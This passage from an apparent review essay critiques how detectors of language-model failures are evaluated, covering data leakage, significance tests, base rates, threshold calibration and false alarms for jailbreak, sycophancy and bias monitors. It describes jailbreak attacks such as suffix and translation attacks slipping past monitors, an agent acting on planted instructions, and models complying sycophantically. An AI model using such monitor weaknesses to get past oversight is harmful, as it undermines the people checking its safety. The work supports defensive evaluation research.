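The classifier would use the same folds, penalty and class weights as NeuroCogMap's detector. If NeuroCogMap still clearly outperformed it, the lead would be much better evidence that internal activity contains something these summaries miss. For sycophancy, the set of summaries should also include the change in the answer's log-probability when the user's opinion is removed.

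### Near-copies in training and test data

Cross-validation trains a detector on some cases and tests it on others, but the test cases may be near-copies of the training cases. A question might appear with the options in a different order, or a harmful request in several wordings. If a model fails on one version, it will often fail on the others, so a detector can score well by recognising the question or request rather than the failure.

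Random folds make such overlap almost unavoidable. If a question has $m$ other versions in a large dataset and the researchers use five folds, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is about

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^m$$

This is 80% for one other version and 96% for two.

Sun and colleagues balance the labels across folds but don't mention grouping by question or template. The risk may be as serious for JBB-Behaviors as for BBQ's templates. They analyse 3,676 records from JBB-Behaviors, and the public benchmark lists 100 harmful behaviours, so many of the behaviours probably have dozens of records each.

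A probe with thousands of inputs has more room to memorise particular questions than a classifier with 12, so leakage might raise the probe's score more than NeuroCogMap's. Perplexity involves no training, so it can't benefit from leakage. Near-copies between the training and test sets could therefore inflate NeuroCogMap's lead over perplexity and shrink its lead over the probe.

A grouped split prevents the problem by putting every version of a question in the same fold. For BBQ the group would be the template, and for jailbreaks it would be the underlying request with all its disguised versions. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise choosing the group according to what will be new when the system is in use. In one of their medical examples, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the aim is to classify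 new people. By the same reasoning, 3,676 responses to about 100 requests give much less information about new requests than 3,676 independent cases would. Repeating a faulty split many times doesn't help, because the average score can be stable and still too high.

### Why a t-test over folds overstates certainty

Sun and colleagues use paired t-tests to mark differences in AUROC as significant, but don't specify what the pairs are. If each pair is the two detectors' scores on one fold of the five-fold cross-validation, there are only five differences, and they are not independent because any two training sets share three quarters of their cases. An unusual group of examples can therefore shift the differences on several folds in the same direction.

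Let $\bar d$ be the average difference over $K$ folds and $S^2$ the variance of the differences. The ordinary test divides $\bar d$ by $\sqrt{S^2/K}$. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed a larger standard error, which *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) sets out. It adds the ratio of test cases to training cases, which is $1/(K-1)$ here:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)S^2}}$$

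With five folds, the correction makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. Suppose one detector leads by 0.030 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.020 between folds. The ordinary test gives $t = 3.35$ and a p-value of 0.03, but the corrected one gives $t = 2.24$ and a p-value of 0.09.

Repeating the five folds with new random splits adds less information than it seems to. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) explains that repetition on a fixed dataset measures how much the result depends on the split, not how much it would change with a new sample of data. With 100 repetitions, the $1/K$ term in the formula falls to 1/500, but the 1/4 term stays the same. An ordinary t-test on those 500 differences leaves out the 1/4 term, so it would overstate $t$ by a factor of about 11.

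The correction is only approximate. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no unbiased estimate of the variance exists for cross-validation, and *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) restates this result. In one case analysed in *Non-normal Limits*, the correction is too cautious with few folds and not cautious enough with many. It is still a reasonable choice for a small dataset. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) uses it for repeated folds and cites a 2004 comparison by Bouckaert and Frank that recommended it.

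With enough data, a better test avoids folds altogether:

1. Set aside a group of questions that neither detector uses for training or tuning.
2. Train both detectors on the rest, then score the same responses to the questions set aside.
3. Draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to each question together, and recompute the difference in AUROC.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

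An interval that excludes zero is good evidence that one trained detector is better on questions of this kind. The interval doesn't account for the effect of different training data, so the researchers should also retrain both detectors on several samples. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) offers tests for cross-validation results, with a standard error based on the number of cases rather than folds. Those tests suit error rates, which are averages over single cases, but AUROC compares pairs of cases and needs an adapted version.

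### A ladder of detectors

Matching the conditions makes a comparison fair, but finding where a gain comes from requires a series of detectors, each adding one thing to the last, rather than a single baseline. All of them should use the same responses, labels and grouped splits.

| Detector | What a gain over the row above suggests |
|---|---|
| Word counts | Starting point: how far wording separates the classes |
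| Judge model | Identifying the failure requires understanding the text |
| Fitted likelihood features | The model's probabilities reveal something the judge misses |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states reveal more than those probabilities |
| SAE probe | SAE features make the information easier to learn |
| Randomly grouped SAE features | Adding features together helps, whatever the groups |
| NeuroCogMap's parcels and the links between them | These particular groups, and the links between them, matter |

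Scores don't have to rise from row to row. Likelihood features may do worse than a good judge and still contain information the judge misses, but only a detector that combines the two can show this. Random grouping will probably lose information compared with an SAE probe. It is included as a fair comparison for the last row, the only one that depends on the parcels.

To build the random groups, researchers would shuffle SAE features among the parcels, keeping each parcel's number of features from each layer. They would then repeat the selection and training as for the real parcels. If the real parcels scored higher than 99 of 100 random groupings, the grouping would clearly matter. If they scored near the middle of the random groupings, NeuroCogMap's score would come from the SAE features and the 12-number summary, and would not support its grouping of features into named parcels. Sun and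 colleagues already have most of the code. They shuffled features among parcels of fixed size to show that their groups are stable, and used random clusters as a baseline for the parcel descriptions, but they don't report either control for detection.

The last row should also be split in two. Six of the 12 numbers describe how active the parcels and capabilities are, and the other six describe how their activity varies together. If failures are breakdowns in coordination, a detector with only the first six should do worse.

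There is a further reason to run that test. The links are correlations over the tokens of an answer, rescaled with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For BBQ's disability category, Sun and colleagues report that the average strength of one link differed by 7.80 between fair and biased answers. A correlation of 0.999 has a $z$ of only 3.8, so many of the correlations behind that difference must have been almost perfect. Very short answers would produce such correlations, since two points always have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 unless one of the values stays constant. The links may therefore partly reflect answer length. A detector that uses only the number of tokens would be a quick check, and it belongs in the comparison as the simplest baseline.

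### Whether internal signals add to text

An internal detector can lose to a text classifier and still be useful, if it catches failures that the text classifier misses. The way to find out is to combine them:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{\text{text}} + \beta_2 s_{\text{internal}}$$

Here $s_{\text{text}}$ and $s_{\text{internal}}$ are the two detectors' scores. Researchers fit this model on training data and compare its AUROC on new questions with the text detector's. The scores used for fitting must come from cases that neither detector trained on. Otherwise a text classifier that has memorised its training data will look too reliable, and the combination will give the internal score too little weight.

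McKenzie and colleagues come close to this test with their two-stage filter, which averages the probe's and monitor's scores for uncertain cases. The combination beat the probe even when the monitor was a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which alone did worse than the probe. They infer that the two detectors provide complementary information.

That is plausible, but averaging can help even when two detectors use the same evidence, because some of their random errors cancel. Suppose two text classifiers each have an AUROC of 0.76, with bell-shaped scores and independent errors. Their average would have an AUROC of about 0.84. Two classifiers trained on the same text would share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but a comparison still has to control for it. The combination of text and internal signals should have to beat a combination of two different text detectors with the same training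 data and a similar budget.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels directly checks the whole procedure. Researchers assign the existing labels to responses at random, then repeat every step, including feature selection. No detector can predict random labels, so the AUROC should average 0.5. A clearly higher average means information about the test labels is reaching the detector, for example because researchers selected the features before splitting the data.

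The same shuffles provide a significance test. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 999 label shuffles gives a score as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.001. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) raises the question of whether to form new folds after each shuffle. Stratified folds should be formed again, because the old ones no longer balance the new labels. A low p-value shows that the detector does better than chance, but not that it beats a baseline.

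A control task can expose near-copies. Researchers give each question a random label and apply it to every version of that question, so a detector can succeed only by recognising questions it has seen before. If it scores 0.80 with random folds and 0.50 with grouped ones, near-copies gave it an advantage. Ordinary shuffling won't expose this because it gives two versions of the same question unrelated labels, so recognising the question doesn't help. Running the control task on each detector would also show which memorises most.

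### Small models and frontier models

The fullest comparisons so far use open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that tests on larger models, other architectures and other kinds of training are needed to show which parts of the organisation are general. The smaller of their two Gemma models is a base model with SAEs at all 26 layers, while the larger is a trained assistant with SAEs at only three, so a difference in their results could come from size, training or SAE coverage.

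McKenzie and colleagues tested probes at a larger scale, on models from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, and found that they performed about as well as medium-sized monitors. These results are some evidence that plain probes will remain useful as models grow, but they provide little evidence about parcels or about detecting a model's own failures.

For current frontier models, even the ranking of the detectors is unknown. Larger models may represent harmful intent more clearly, which would help probes, but stronger language models also make better judges. Better safety training could leave so few failures that researchers would need very large test sets to compare detectors. Many frontier models also write long reasoning before they answer, so a detector that covers only the answer might miss the step that led the model to comply. Developers could run every detector on their own models, but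 outsiders who receive only text can't use those that need access to the model's internals.

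## False alarms, thresholds and unfamiliar traffic

A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its detector catches 80% of harmful requests at a 5% FPR. It flags 8 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. This share is the detector's precision. It depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all requests that are harmful:

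$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The same detector looks very different at other base rates.

| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 800 | 640 | 460 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

AUROC would be the same in every row, because it compares one harmful case with one harmless case, however rare harmful cases are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the concern about base rates to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting break-ins to computer systems.

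Research tests often resemble the last row. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests its detector, MTK, on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. At a 1% FPR, MTK caught 74% of one kind of attack, with a precision of 99%. With 10 attacks in 10,000 requests, the same rates would give a precision of about 7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a base rate of 8% for malicious requests as its closest proxy for real use, but a specific serious harm could be far rarer.

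### How many false alarms are affordable

The acceptable FPR depends on what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. A 5% FPR can therefore be acceptable when a flag only triggers a second check, but would be about a hundred times too high for blocking requests in a system like this one.

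False alarms also build up over repeated checks. If a detector checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this point about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

In one of Gao's tests, an agent given planted instructions attempted each task ten times. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.922 which attempts would be unsafe. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt. Gao considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion, but the example shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee detection at a strict threshold.

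### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

To set a threshold, researchers usually score a collection of harmless prompts and choose the value that only a small share of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues write the rule as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $\alpha$ is the target FPR and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall. The calibration data $C$ are the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. The reference data $R$ are the examples the detector learns from or compares new prompts with. Changing $C$ moves only the threshold, but changing $R$ can also change the scores.

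Besides MTK, the linear probe and windowed perplexity, Tehabsim and colleagues tested two other internal detectors on the same four models. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples. Gradients describe how small changes to the model's weights would affect its output. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states at the end of a prompt align with a direction associated with refusals.

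The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. The table gives the percentage flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
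| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of these figures are higher. The number of prompts doesn't explain the problem either, because an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR. Results were similar on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

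The main reason is that Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them is too low. MTK and the probe also include Dolly prompts in their reference data, which could make those prompts look especially safe. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, since windowed perplexity uses no reference data and also exceeded its target on every model.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought the false positive rates close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of the higher rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

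Low false-alarm targets also require many calibration prompts. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless prompts. The chance that the true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator needs 59 prompts for an FPR of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Gao uses this calculation to decide when a test has too little data to set a threshold. The guarantee applies only if the calibration prompts resemble future traffic.

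Low false-alarm rates on curated tests are weak evidence about real use. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), an internal detector called HERALD flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven harmless benchmarks. The average includes code and mathematics sets on which HERALD raised no false alarms. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the model.

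Specialists may trigger far more false alarms than other users. An earlier Anthropic system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. A company with few chemists among its users would miss this if it looked only at its average false positive rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports false positives on random traffic separately from those on harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, which makes such differences easier to find.

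### How the choice of metric reverses the ranking

The table shows Tehabsim and colleagues' results on Llama-2, with thresholds set on ToxicChat. The detection rates are averages across twelve kinds of attack, all weighted equally.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Caught at 1% target | Caught at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
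| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

MTK has a much higher AUROC than perplexity. But at the 1% FPR target, perplexity caught more attacks, even though its actual FPR was lower (0.6%, compared with 1.4% for MTK).

Perplexity has the higher average at this threshold because it catches every prompt from one suffix attack, SAA, which alone adds 8.3 percentage points to its average over the twelve kinds of attack. MTK catches no SAA prompts at this threshold. On the other eleven kinds, MTK averages 13.6% and perplexity 9.6%, so the reversal depends on including SAA. Perplexity does poorly on fluent attacks, which is why its AUROC over all twelve kinds is close to chance.

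On the other three models, MTK caught more attacks than perplexity did at the 1% target. MTK had a higher AUROC than the linear probe on Llama-3 and Mistral, but it caught fewer attacks at this target. On Llama-3, the probe caught 41.6% and MTK caught 17.4%. On Mistral, the figures were 28.6% and 16.0%. MTK did better than the probe on Vicuna. The probe's 41.6% was the highest average for any internal detector on any model at this target.

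A detector can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate for one kind of attack if its scores for that attack are bunched just below the threshold. If every attack prompt scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold set for a 5% FPR catches none of the attack prompts, and one set for 7% catches them all. MTK came close to this for SAA on Llama-2, catching 11.4% of the attack prompts at an actual FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

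In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more on at least one kind of attack but caught under 20% of those attacks at the 5% target. These often included attacks that translate a request into another language. Other failures were ranking problems, which no threshold could fix. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it almost always scored harmless prompts higher than those attacks.

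The best detector depends on the false-alarm target, even in the developers' own tests. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' results for another suffix attack, at a 0.1% FPR, a hidden-state classifier called HSF caught 12% and HiddenDetect caught 3%. At a 1% FPR, HSF caught 19% and HiddenDetect caught 52%.

### What a combination could catch

On Llama-3, at a 1% target false positive rate (FPR), the linear probe caught none of the SAA prompts and perplexity caught all of them. Flagging a prompt when either detector does would raise the average detection rate from 41.6% to at least 49.9%. The combined FPR would be at most 1.4%, the sum of the two detectors' actual rates. A fair test would lower both FPRs to keep the combined rate within 1%, which would reduce the gain.

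Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence that internal and text-based detectors complement each other. They set every classifier or combination to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then tested each on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. A linear probe combined with a separate language-model classifier missed fewer attacks than two language-model classifiers combined. The language-model classifiers' scores also correlated more closely with each other than with the probe's, so the gain is unlikely to come only from averaging two detectors. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores using the test data, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked almost as well. The test covered only weapons-related requests, so the advantage may not carry over to other behaviours.

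### Changing the reference prompts

MTK may catch few SAA prompts because its threshold is wrong or because its reference prompts are. To tell these explanations apart, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts, retrained its outlier detector and reset the threshold to give a 5% FPR. In one version, the replacements resembled SAA prompts but did not overlap with the test set. In the control, they were ordinary harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of SAA prompts caught, followed by the average for the other eleven kinds of attack.

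| Model | Original reference set | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.0 / 55.5 | 70.6 / 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 100 / 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 / 47.2 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 / 56.3 | 0.9 / 55.9 | 100 / 49.2 |

On three models, the SAA-like prompts greatly improved detection of SAA, while ordinary replacements did not, so the improvement came from the content of the new prompts. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK also became worse at detecting other attacks. On Mistral, it became worse at detecting both SAA and other attacks. These results show that operators who add examples of a missed attack to improve its detection would need to retest everything else afterwards.

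A result based on one reference set could also depend partly on formatting errors in that set. On Llama-2, three badly formatted entries in one source of harmful prompts often ranked close to SAA prompts. Over 50 random draws, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these entries in the reference set, and replacing them with normal prompts lowered it.

Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their tables to rank the detectors. They used the official version of GradSafe only for Llama-2 and adapted it for the other models. They adapted HiddenDetect, which was built for models that also accept images, for every model. ToxicChat and WildChat are only proxies for a company's own traffic, and an automated system labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections. Good results on a fixed set of published attacks don't show that a detector would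 work against people who adapt their prompts to evade it.

### Matching the model's own refusals

Another way to make comparisons fair is to allow each detector as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produce. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, did this for 15 models. They trained detectors on ordinary examples and tested them on 2,248 reworded prompts. Some presented harmful requests persuasively or in disguise, and others made harmless requests sound alarming.

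On familiar prompts, every internal detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, the models refused a median of 32.1% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones. The table gives median results for other detectors at the same number of false alarms. The first three were trained on 2,000 examples of each class.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 0.809 | 31.5% |
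| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The probe clearly beat word counts, but it did only about as well as a classifier using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes from the text. A simpler internal detector caught 43.9% when it used the hidden state just before the reply. Its score closely followed the model's decision to refuse, so it is less useful for catching requests the model is fully willing to answer.

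Mishra and colleagues found that whether internal detectors beat the models' refusals depended on which harmless prompts they used to count false alarms. When they used only harmless requests with alarming words, detectors trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusals did. But at the same threshold, one of these detectors, a linear probe, flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%. When the researchers set the threshold on these harmless jailbreak-style requests instead, the detectors did worse than refusals.

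### Ordinary traffic for sycophancy and bias

The harmless cases for a sycophancy detector should include the many conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user for good reason. The user may state a correct fact, share a strong essay or ask for help with a sensible decision they have already made. Sun and colleagues compared sycophantic responses with independent ones on benchmark prompts and did not measure false alarms in such conversations.

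Sun and colleagues found that activity linked to common-sense and logical reasoning was relatively stronger in the sycophantic responses they studied. If their detector relies on that difference, it might raise a false alarm on ordinary help with a mathematics problem.

A realistic base rate would also make the detector look worse. Suppose 500 of 10,000 ordinary responses are sycophantic. NeuroCogMap reports an AUROC of 0.685 for Gemma2-2B in the Answer setting. If the scores are bell-shaped, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 84 of the 500 at a 5% FPR and raise 475 false alarms. Blocking or rewriting every flagged response would be unreasonable, but a 5% FPR might be acceptable if each flag made the system answer again without the user's opinion and compare the two answers.

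For social bias, ordinary traffic includes many answers that mention age, disability or nationality because the question requires it. A summary of a news story may have to identify the older of two people, and the right answer to a question about exercise may depend on a person's disability. BBQ's ambiguous questions contain no such cases, so near-perfect scores on them don't show how often a detector would flag correct answers. A company that uses flags to choose responses for an occasional audit could tolerate a false positive rate of a few percent, but if it blocked flagged answers, the same rate could stop people from getting accurate information about their own circumstances.

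Yang and colleagues measured the false-alarm rates of language-model judges on sycophancy and bias, but they used constructed tasks with equal numbers of faulty and acceptable responses. To estimate the rates in ordinary use, researchers would need people to label a random sample of real conversations. They would also need to check some unflagged responses, because the flagged ones can't show how many failures the detector missed.
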